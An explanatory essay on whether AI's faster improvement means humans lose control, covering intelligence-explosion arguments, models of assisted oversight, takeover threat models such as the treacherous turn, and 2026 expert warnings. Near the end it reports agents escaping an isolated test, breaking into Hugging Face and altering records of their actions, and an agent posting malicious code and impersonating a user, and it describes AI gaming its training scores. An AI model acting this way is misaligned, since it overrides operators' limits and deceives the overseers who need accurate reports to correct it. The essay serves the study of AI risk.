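# Does AI's Faster Improvement Mean Humans Lose Control?

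## What improvement speed, capability and control mean

According to the speed argument, people will eventually lose control of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build, because those systems improve over months while human abilities change over generations. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop AI systems, or the course of events those systems drive. Many who make the argument also fear disempowerment, a lasting loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future.

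The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this runaway acceleration the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. The process behind the explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop better AI systems, which then contribute more.

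The philosopher David Chalmers stopped there when he quoted the passage in *The Singularity* (2010). Good's sentence goes on to require that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as the fuller quotation in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* shows. The writer James Barrat remarks in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people often leave out this half of the sentence.

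The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a shorter version of the argument in a December 2014 interview, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said full AI would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Good argued that a machine already better than any person would improve rapidly, whereas Hawking argued that rapid improvement would put the machine ahead. In these passages, neither explains how being more capable than humans would give a machine control over them.

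### Four things called speed

Improvement speed is how fast an agent's abilities grow, which is what Good and Hawking both had in mind. Capability is what the agent can do now. Someone in their first year of piano lessons may improve faster than a concert pianist and still play far worse for a decade. The capability gap is the difference in ability between AI systems and the people (or people with tools) who direct them. It depends on where each side starts, how fast each improves, and how long the growth lasts.

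Operating speed is how fast an agent thinks or acts on a given task. A pocket calculator has a very high operating speed but an improvement speed of zero. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine because it operates too fast, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. In one of his examples, a driver sees danger but hits a wall before the brakes can stop the car. Wiener wrote that people can in principle criticise anything a machine does, but their criticism may come long after it matters. The delay can also last months. In another example, a factory owner programs the plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

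People also use "speed" to mean either how quickly new technologies appear, including new AI systems and the weapons and medicines that AI helps invent, or how quickly society changes as a result. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) divides speed in nearly the same four ways. These four speeds can differ. A laboratory may hold a much better system for months without releasing it, and a medicine may exist for years before most clinics use it.

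Operating speed and improvement speed can also increase each other. Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which human-level AI systems design faster processors and then run on them, cutting a two-year design cycle to one year, then to six months. He called the two explosions logically independent, since thinking the same thoughts faster does not count as greater intelligence. High operating speed would still raise improvement speed wherever the main delay is the designers' thinking time. It would help much less where the main delay is something else, such as building factories or running experiments.

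### What counts as human improvement

Hawking compared machines only with human biology. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* gives figures for this comparison: computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, while genetic engineering would take about 18 years to show any benefit in people. These figures measure different things, a doubling time for hardware and the wait for a first result. Doubling memory is also not the same as doubling ability, and Chalmers, writing four years earlier, thought software was a bigger bottleneck for AI than hardware.

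People also improve by learning and by passing on what they have learned, which is culture. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared rates of change in human technologies with rates of change in the bodies of animals. Both kinds of change look faster when researchers measure them over shorter periods, and the periods for culture are often short. Perreault corrected for this and still found culture faster, even after allowing for the length of a species' generations. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* proposes that human change has been shifting steadily from genes to culture. So when Hawking compared AI with biological evolution, he chose the slowest way that people improve. However, changing faster than genes does not show that culture can keep up with AI, and neither work compares the two.

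Tools and institutions, such as a surveyor's satellite receiver or a company's accounts department, also let people do things that no unaided person can. Hawking's BBC interview began with a question about one such tool, his new communication system, which Intel had built with the machine-learning firm SwiftKey. The system suggested the words he might want next and let him speak and write twice as fast as before, without any change in his biology.

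The size of the capability gap therefore depends on which humans the AI is compared with. An AI system may far outperform a lone engineer but only slightly outperform an assisted overseer, meaning a person or organisation that uses AI tools to check other AI systems. Measuring the gap also assumes, as Chalmers states openly, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. If ability is instead a set of separate skills, AI systems can be far ahead of humans in some and behind in others, and the gap has to be measured separately for each skill.

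### Grades of control

There is no agreed definition of losing control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found none in AI research, law, or industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Official definitions also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a system escaped and engineers shut it down a few days later, the incident could meet the European definition but not the report's.

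*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It describes control as having levels, where losing a lower level need not mean losing a higher one. For the speed argument, three grades of control are enough. In the first, a person chooses each action a system takes. In the second, a person leaves the actions to the system but can still correct or stop it. In the third, people keep a lasting say in the future, whatever particular systems do.

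Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company. The company sets the routes and deadlines, and the driver decides when to brake and which lane to take. Nobody at head office makes these driving decisions, or could make them in time. The company loses little by leaving them to the driver, since it can still change a route, recall a truck or dismiss a driver, and it still decides which towns to serve next year. It matters little that the drivers drive better than the managers, or that a new driver improves every week while the managers don't.

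If a driver turned off the phone and stole the truck, the company would lose the power to correct that driver but hardly any of its say over the business. It could lose that say less visibly if one haulier came to carry all its parcels and no other firm could replace that haulier. The company could still cancel the contract at any time, but the power to cancel would be worth less because using it would ruin the company.

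*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scale of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At one end, people choose each action and the system follows their orders literally, which Yampolskiy considers unsafe because literal obedience can do harm. In the middle, the system interprets orders with common sense or works out what the person probably wants. At the other end, it acts without waiting for orders, based on what it believes people would approve of, and this full delegation amounts to losing control. Each step towards full delegation makes the system less likely to cause harm by taking orders literally, but also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

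Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" reach a compatible view by starting from responsibility. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains their two conditions. First, a system's behaviour must vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Second, at least one person in the chain of design or operation must understand what the system can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Both conditions can hold even if no person chooses any of the system's individual actions, though the paper calls them demanding for AI systems that act on their own.

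According to Chin and colleagues, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and every part of the loop takes time. Wiener compared the failure of such a loop to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, an off switch does not help an operator who learns too late that they needed to press it.

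According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), earlier writing on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not. More recent work also describes people losing control gradually, through drift and dependency. The threshold view fits the ability to stop a particular system, which people can lose in an afternoon. People could also lose their lasting say while every off switch still works, and the gradual view fits that kind of loss.

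### The argument with its missing premises

With these terms the speed argument can stand in full:

1. AI abilities grow faster than human abilities.
2. The difference lasts until AI systems are, and remain, far more capable than people with their tools and institutions. (Left out of the bare statement.)
3. Greater capability turns into power over what happens. (Left out.)
4. AI systems pursue aims that diverge from ours, or people delegate decisions to them in ways they cannot reverse. (Left out.)
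5. People cannot effectively correct the systems or the course of events. (Left out.)
6. Therefore people lose control, and if the loss lasts, humanity is disempowered.

A case from Wiener's article shows that line 6 does not follow directly from line 1. By 1960, checkers programs that learned from 10 to 20 hours of play and training could clearly outplay their programmers, having improved far faster than they had. Wiener wrote that such programs escape "completely effective control", which is true of their moves. But the programmers could still end the game. Skill at checkers gave the programs no power outside it, and nobody had let them make any important decisions. The dispute is about whether general-purpose AI differs from the checkers programs in these respects.

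Chalmers claimed only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will to build it, or active prevention. He defined superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The lasting gap in line 2 need not be this large, but it still raises the questions of what unequal growth rates imply about who leads and by how much, whether AI can keep improving at its present speed, and how much people gain from their own AI tools.

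Capability is also different from power. Chalmers's formal argument ends with the existence of superintelligence and leaves open who would then be in charge. Wiener thought that intelligence and subservience conflict, and supposed that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated their duller masters. But they remained slaves, because Roman law and force backed their masters. Line 3 therefore involves two questions, whether institutions can control agents more capable than the people who run them, and whether people keep some economic leverage when machines do most things better.

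Good and Hawking each gave a version of line 4. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings. Hawking told a London conference in 2015 that people must make sure the computers have "goals aligned with ours", according to *Stephen Hawking on A.I*. Alignment now usually means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. The other half of line 4 does not require the AI to have a hostile or mistaken aim. Uuk and colleagues describe a passive loss of control, in which competition and trust lead people to delegate decisions until those decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Delegation means handing a decision to an AI system without reviewing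 each choice it makes. The questions here are whether a faster-improving AI with the wrong aims would escape control, and whether people would hand over control step by step.

The argument needs more than diverging aims. Uuk and colleagues point out that alignment with the developer is sufficient but not necessary for control, because safety measures can restrain a system that has the wrong aims. Line 5 is the claim that such measures will not work. It adds little on the delegation branch, because a delegation that people cannot reverse is already a failure of correction. Whether line 5 is true depends on oversight, which means checking what an AI system does and acting on the results. Improvement speed directly affects oversight, because a check made on one version of a system may not hold for the next. The evidence review by Uuk and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers models released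 up to mid-2025.

Wiener's remedy was for human understanding of machines to develop in step with their performance. People could try to achieve this by checking faster or by slowing improvement, so line 5 raises the questions of whether checking can keep pace with capability and whether people can set the pace of AI improvement. Good came to doubt that people could hold the machines back. His 1965 paper opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", and he gave international competition as the reason.

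## What follows from unequal growth rates, and what does not

The speed argument begins with two growth rates, and simple arithmetic shows how much follows from them. Let human ability start at H₀ and grow at a steady rate h. Let AI ability start lower, at A₀, and grow at a faster steady rate a. AI draws level with people after a time of

t = ln(H₀/A₀) / (a − h)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling once a year is a rate of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

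Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system has a thousandth of human ability and doubles its ability every year, while human ability grows by 1% a year. The system catches up in about ten years. If it doubles every four months, it catches up in just over three. Starting from a millionth of human ability only doubles the wait, so a large human lead lasts much less time than its size suggests. Human growth makes almost no difference, since without it the system that doubles every year would catch up less than two months sooner.

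If the growth rates last, the ratio between the two abilities keeps growing after the crossing. Ten years later, the system that doubles every year is about 900 times as able as people. Unequal growth rates can therefore produce the wide gap in line 2 of the speed argument, but only if a single number can capture ability.

### Growth that slows or stops

If AI ability levels off below the human level, AI never catches up. If it levels off at three times today's human level, AI overtakes people, but people who improve by 1% a year catch up after 110 years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) lists several possible ceilings on AI ability. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have a best possible design. Training data lack much of what people know but cannot put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would need to run experiments, and could not predict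 some chaotic systems. A ceiling helps people only if it is low, and nobody knows how far above human ability most of these ceilings are.

The growth rate can also change over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that help improve algorithms while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. In this model, growth slows if making algorithms 1% more efficient, so that they need about 1% less computation for the same result, raises the yearly amount of further improvement by less than 1%. If the increase is more than 1%, growth accelerates without outside help. Good's intelligence explosion requires this acceleration. The ability of machines to design machines does not guarantee it, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

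Even if growth accelerates, its rate probably has a limit. Ord calls the time that one round of improvement takes the "generation time". A round may take seconds for the software wrapped around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips. If generation time cannot fall below some minimum, and each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes a fast exponential and does not reach infinity in a finite time. Ord does not find this reassuring, since even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

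A trend that has looked exponential so far may also consist of several shorter ones. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits recent progress into two technologies, the base models and the reasoning methods added later. Each can improve steeply at first and then level off, while the combined curve still looks exponential. The trend would then last only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the economists behind the model of self-improvement, reviewed reasons an acceleration might stop early, such as shortages of data or computing power. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

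### Capability has no agreed scale

The crossing formula uses a number for ability, and researchers disagree about how to assign it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually compare by Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning, ignoring draws. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, increasing tenfold each decade. Ord finds it unclear which is the better description of the same improvement.

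The same difficulty affects the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an agent completes 50% of the time. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain how this number can rise steeply while an agent's error rate changes little. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of finishing a chain of 69 steps. An agent that gets 0.1% wrong has an even chance of finishing 693, so cutting the error rate by less than one percentage point makes the task length ten times greater.

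Some writers treat growth in task length as growth in capability itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling trend to 2030 and projects AI roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, though it adds that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. A 5,000-fold increase in task length, or about 12 doublings, would take a model from four-minute tasks to tasks of about eight working weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It is closer to what a new hire who does not know the company could do in that time, and most of the tasks measured come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether every kind of difficulty, such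 as that of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, can sensibly be measured in hours.

Whether a gap grows or closes can depend on the scale used to measure it. Fogelson and colleagues compare AI developers whose effective compute (training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grows at different exponential rates. They prove that the gap in performance eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions answered correctly. On measures without a limit, such as task length, the gap can last forever. The proof requires the slower side to keep improving too, so it does not apply to people whose abilities stay the same.

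Chess shows why both kinds of measure matter for control. A program 100 times as strong as a human champion, measured by its odds of winning, wins 99% of its games against that champion. A program 10,000 times as strong wins 99.99%. The champion would hardly notice the difference, but the stronger program would win 99% of its games against the weaker one. A growing gap on the unlimited scale may not matter to people who only need an AI system to do a job well enough. But if a system works against its overseer, the two are in a contest, and being slightly worse can mean losing nearly every time when only the winner is rewarded.

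Some measures that compare AI with people also stop working once agents beat humans at every level of spending, as METR (2026) found in a review of rival measures of agent ability. For example, there is no longer an amount of money at which a human would start to outperform the agent. If the speed argument is right, these measures would fail just when the gap is large. The ratio between human and agent costs for the same result would still work.

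### When an assisted overseer keeps up

People do not have to match an AI system's ability in order to control it. They have to be able to check it, and they can use AI tools to do so. A simple model of such an assisted overseer sets

overseer's ability = H^(1−θ) · A^θ

where θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of AI's improvement reaches the overseer. At θ = 0 the overseer works unaided. At θ = 1 the overseer's ability rises in step with AI's.

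Checking may also become harder as AI improves. Suppose that safe checking requires ability proportional to A^s. If s is 0, a better system is no harder to check, just as a load test is no harder to run on a bridge designed by a better engineer. If s is 1, a system twice as able needs an overseer twice as able. An s above 1 is also possible, for instance if systems' ability to hide their faults grows faster than their other abilities, and then no value of θ in this model would be enough.

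Human ability changes so slowly by comparison that h can be set to zero. Each doubling of AI ability then multiplies the overseer's ability by 2^θ and the required ability by 2^s. If θ is at least as large as s, an overseer who starts with enough ability always has enough. If θ is smaller, control fails after

t = ln(margin) / ((s − θ)a)

where the margin is the overseer's ability at the start divided by the ability that safe checking requires.

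Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months. Suppose AI ability grows at that rate, the overseer starts with ten times the required ability, s is 0.8, and θ is 0.5. Each doubling of AI ability then cuts the remaining margin by about a fifth, and control fails after 3.7 years. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured θ or s for oversight in general.

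| Assumptions | Time until control fails |
|---|---|
| θ = 0.5, s = 0.8, margin of 10, doubling every 4 months | 3.7 years |
| Human ability also grows by 1% a year | 3.7 years |
| AI doubles every 8 months | 7.4 years |
| Margin of 100 | 7.4 years |
| θ = 0.7 | 11 years |
| s = 0.6 | 11 years |
| θ = 0.8 | never |

Halving AI's growth rate delays the failure as much as a margin ten times as large would, but neither prevents it. In this model, AI's growth rate affects when control fails, while whether it fails at all depends on how θ compares with s. The lack of an agreed scale matters less here than it did for the crossing formula, because squaring every AI ability score would double a and halve both θ and s without changing the date.

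*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar condition with a model in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. In the model, the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens unless verification grows along with AI's capabilities. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison between the skill of an overseer and the skill of the system it oversees. Each rises with general ability at its own rate, and the rates differ from task to task.

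An overseer could easily overestimate θ. Catalini and colleagues warn that when AI checks AI, the two can share blind spots, which gives people false confidence. A checking tool might reach θ = 0.8 on ordinary software bugs but only 0.5 on faults it shares with the system it checks. An overseer who tested the tool on ordinary bugs would expect to keep control forever, but would lose it in 3.7 years.

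The model also assumes, optimistically, that tools can make up for any shortage of human ability. If a person has to understand the final answer and no tool can do this for them, θ falls to 0 once the answers exceed what that person can understand. A tenfold margin would then last less than 17 months. But s may fall if developers build systems that are easy to inspect, and a lower s helps exactly as much as a higher θ.

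### How much a problem grows before the correction

People still have to correct a fault after they find it. Wiener's factory owner went on making bottles for six months after production should have stopped, and such a delay does more harm when the problem is growing. If a problem doubles every four months and the response takes a year, the problem grows 8-fold before the response arrives. If it doubles every two months, it grows 64-fold. Doubling the growth rate squares the factor by which the problem grows during the delay, so people would have to respond in half the time, six months, to limit the growth to 8-fold again.

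Only some responses can speed up a great deal. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, and that defenders now struggle to patch them fast enough. AI tools might help with the patching. But Anthropic also points out that more intelligence does not let a country hold an election sooner than its constitution allows. A problem that doubles every four months would grow about 4,000-fold between two elections four years apart.

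These figures apply only while the problem keeps growing. A faulty product with a fixed number of customers can harm only a limited number of people. A problem can also grow while faults become rarer. Fogelson and colleagues show this by multiplying how often a system misbehaves by how much harm each case does. If misbehaviour becomes half as common each year while the harm per case doubles every four months, the expected harm still grows fourfold a year.

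Delay also changes the result for the assisted overseer, because with a fixed delay, the speed of AI improvement can determine whether control fails as well as when. People may want to test a checking tool before they rely on it, so the tool is often older than the system it checks. If θ and s are both 0.8, a tenfold margin would last forever with up-to-date tools. With tools that are always a year old, the margin drops to about twofold and stays there if AI doubles every four months. If AI doubles every two months, the same lag leaves the overseer with little more than a third of the ability that safe checking requires.

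### The price of keeping people in the process

Keeping people involved at every important step is an obvious way to limit both kinds of failure, but it slows everything else down. Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 paper on parallel processors, describes this constraint. *AI's most important number has never been measured* gives a version in which, if a fraction f of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can become at most 1/f times as fast, however much the rest speeds up. If people do a quarter of the work at their old pace, the limit is fourfold, and if they do a tenth, it is tenfold.

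A software release might take 100 hours, ten of them human review. If AI makes the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the release takes 19 hours. At a hundred times as fast, it takes just under 11, nearly all of it human review. A rival that skips the review and does the rest a hundred times as fast finishes in about an hour. Before AI, the review added only a ninth to the time the rest of the work took. Now it makes each release take about ten hours longer than the rival's, which gives the first company a reason to review less.

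Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once AI began producing much more code. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the human share of a task depends on how many of its decisions are new to the AI agent. In Liang's model, the effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows with the size of the task. Giving agents bigger tasks therefore does not shrink the human share, though training them on more kinds of decisions could.

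Steps that don't depend on humans can also slow AI progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, giving the companies 900 times as much thinking to put into AI research. The researchers expected progress to speed up by much less, because testing new algorithms often requires large and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit in the algorithms themselves. If training depends on two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that one's computation to zero would only double overall efficiency. AI progress could jump ahead for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

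Amdahl's law assumes that the slow work has to stay as it is. According to a comment in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an AI system that chose its experiments very well could partly make up for running them slowly, though the slowest step can still hold back a complex process. Similarly, if AI tools let human reviewers work twice as fast, the limit in the software example rises from tenfold to twentyfold. This also raises θ if the reviewers catch as much as before. A company can raise the limit further by having reviewers read only a sample of the changes, but more errors get through.

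### What the arithmetic leaves out

AI's faster growth is enough for it to overtake people only if that growth continues and AI does not reach a limit first. Whether people then lose control depends on how much overseers benefit from the improvement, how much harder checking becomes, and how long corrections take. The formulas also assume that ability rises smoothly, but new AI systems arrive in separate releases. For an overseer with a tenfold margin, and with θ and s both at 0.8, a single release 18 times as able as the last would use up the whole margin on its first day if the overseer's tools predated the release. Ord expects AI-assisted research to make such jumps larger, and society would then have no chance to learn from harm done by intermediate systems.

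None of the formulas accounts for what AI systems aim to do. Control is lost in these formulas when people can no longer check a system properly. But a system that pursued what its users intended might do no harm for years after that, while a system with the wrong aims could do harm much earlier, through one of the faults that even a capable overseer misses.

The formulas also leave out how much power an AI system holds. With the same margin and growth rates, they give the same date for Wiener's checkers programs as for a system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, even though the grid's operators may be unable to switch that system off without causing a blackout.

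## The case that a faster-improving AI escapes human control

People who expect a faster-improving AI to escape human control also make claims about the aims and power of AI systems. In one version of the argument, AI systems become more capable, pursue aims that training failed to align, and overpower people by gaining power faster than anyone can respond. In another, events move too fast for people to make deliberate choices, even if no AI system is hostile.

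### How AI could overpower people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the best-known account of a takeover in *Superintelligence* (2014). He began with an equation for improvement speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After a point Bostrom called the "crossover", the system itself supplies most of it. From then on, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

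The speed of improvement after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, and the first doubling takes a year. If recalcitrance stays the same, each later doubling also takes a year. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the next doublings take two years and then four. If it halves each time, they take six months and then three, and according to the equation, all the remaining doublings happen within the second year. Ord's minimum generation time would prevent intelligence from becoming infinite in that last case. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near the human level, and considered a transition over days, months or a few years more likely than one over decades.

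Fast improvement would be less worrying if the system did what people wanted. Bostrom argued that nothing guarantees this, because a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He also argued that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help it reach the goal. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives an example of how harmless-looking goals can conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two people would still compete if there were too little energy for both projects.

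A system that understood its position would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, since its developers could still retrain it or switch it off. Once it was strong enough, it could stop cooperating, a moment Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good aims, and people would learn more from early accidents that expose a system's aims before it can resist correction. Researchers and governments have less time to act on such "warning shots" if capabilities rise very rapidly, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in a 2021 passage quoted by AI Impacts.

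Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the takeover argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the ones before it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build highly capable AI agents that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
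| Agents that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that seek it but still look worth deploying | 40% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

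Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of the premises is about how fast AI improves. Speed matters most for the fifth, because people have less time to stop a system that gains power quickly. If very fast improvement raised that premise's probability from 40% to 80%, the product would double to about 10%. If better training methods then cut the third premise's probability from 40% to 4%, the product would drop to about 1%.

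Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are far more certain than Carlsmith. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. They point out that machines often pass quickly through the human range. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But a Go program can practise against itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear result, and an AI could not practise gaining power over people in this way.

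*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, argues that the way developers train AI is likely to give it the wrong aims. Carlsmith (2025) restates the argument in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*. Training rewards behaviour, and an AI could behave in highly rewarded ways because it wants to help people or because it has a tangle of strange drives. The difference might show only when the AI has options it never had during training.

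### How events could outrun people

The argument from speed applies even if every AI system does as it is told. In AI Impacts' version, people need time to make choices that are better than random, because they have to notice and understand a problem before it grows, or see it coming and prepare. The faster technology and society change, the less people can do this, until their choices hardly affect what happens. A future that people do not help to choose is likely to be bad by human standards.

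*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Forethought, which published the paper, asks readers to imagine all the progress they would expect by 2125 at the last century's pace happening in ten years. The amount of thinking that AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, so once they can stand in for human researchers, research of every kind speeds up, even without recursive self-improvement.

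Two historical examples give some sense of what a tenfold speed-up would mean. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb would shrink to eight months. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but settled on a naval blockade after about five days. At ten times the pace, they would have had half a day to reconsider.

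Faster technology would not make every event ten times faster, however. The pace of much of the Cuban missile crisis depended on the speed of ships and on leaders who could choose to wait. AI Impacts notes that AI tools could also help people detect and respond to risks sooner, and that it is unclear how much humanity's survival has ever depended on deliberate steering. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI systems, because some decisions will have to be made before the systems that could help with them exist.

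### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) set out both dangers together. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote it with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and others. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

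The argument starts from AI companies' reports on their own research and development. At Anthropic, the share of this work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. Full automation could therefore add the equivalent of millions of researchers, which would enormously increase optimisation power in Bostrom's equation.

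The paper uses r, the returns to research effort, to judge whether growing difficulty would cancel out this extra effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Dong Jing (2026), in *“AI Godfather” Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a Chinese-language summary, reports that estimates of r from three areas of AI research centre on about 1.2 to 1.9. If similar returns continued after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper calls an explosion far from certain. Limited computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it.

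Faster AI improvement could weaken human control by reducing people's role in AI research, as well as by making AI more intelligent than people. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to find faults in AI systems and gradually lose the expertise to repair them. One cited example is an incident from earlier in 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. The agents coordinated without permission, reached the internet, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and tried to alter records of their own actions. More capable systems might keep running outside their operators' computers, where nobody could easily contain them. At the extreme, superintelligent systems could escape control irreversibly and marginalise humanity or drive it extinct.

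Faster defences might not cancel out faster threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person after another.

They ask governments to place auditors inside frontier companies and to require reports on how much research AI does and how fast it is progressing. They also want governments to set safety conditions for further development, possibly including a speed limit on capability growth, and to be able to shut down dangerous experiments. Countries would need ways to verify international agreements on pacing, so that none has to fear falling behind by slowing down, and they would need emergency plans in case control fails anyway. They write that "the window for action may close" once an intelligence explosion begins, and laws and physical safeguards take years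 to build.

In November, Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that month, went further. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In a Toronto lecture quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the odds of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

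Part of Christiano's reasoning, as Field (2026) summarises it in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards AI systems for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example came from the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. To complete its assigned challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the code's maintainers stood in its way, the agent posed as another user to persuade them that the change was reasonable.

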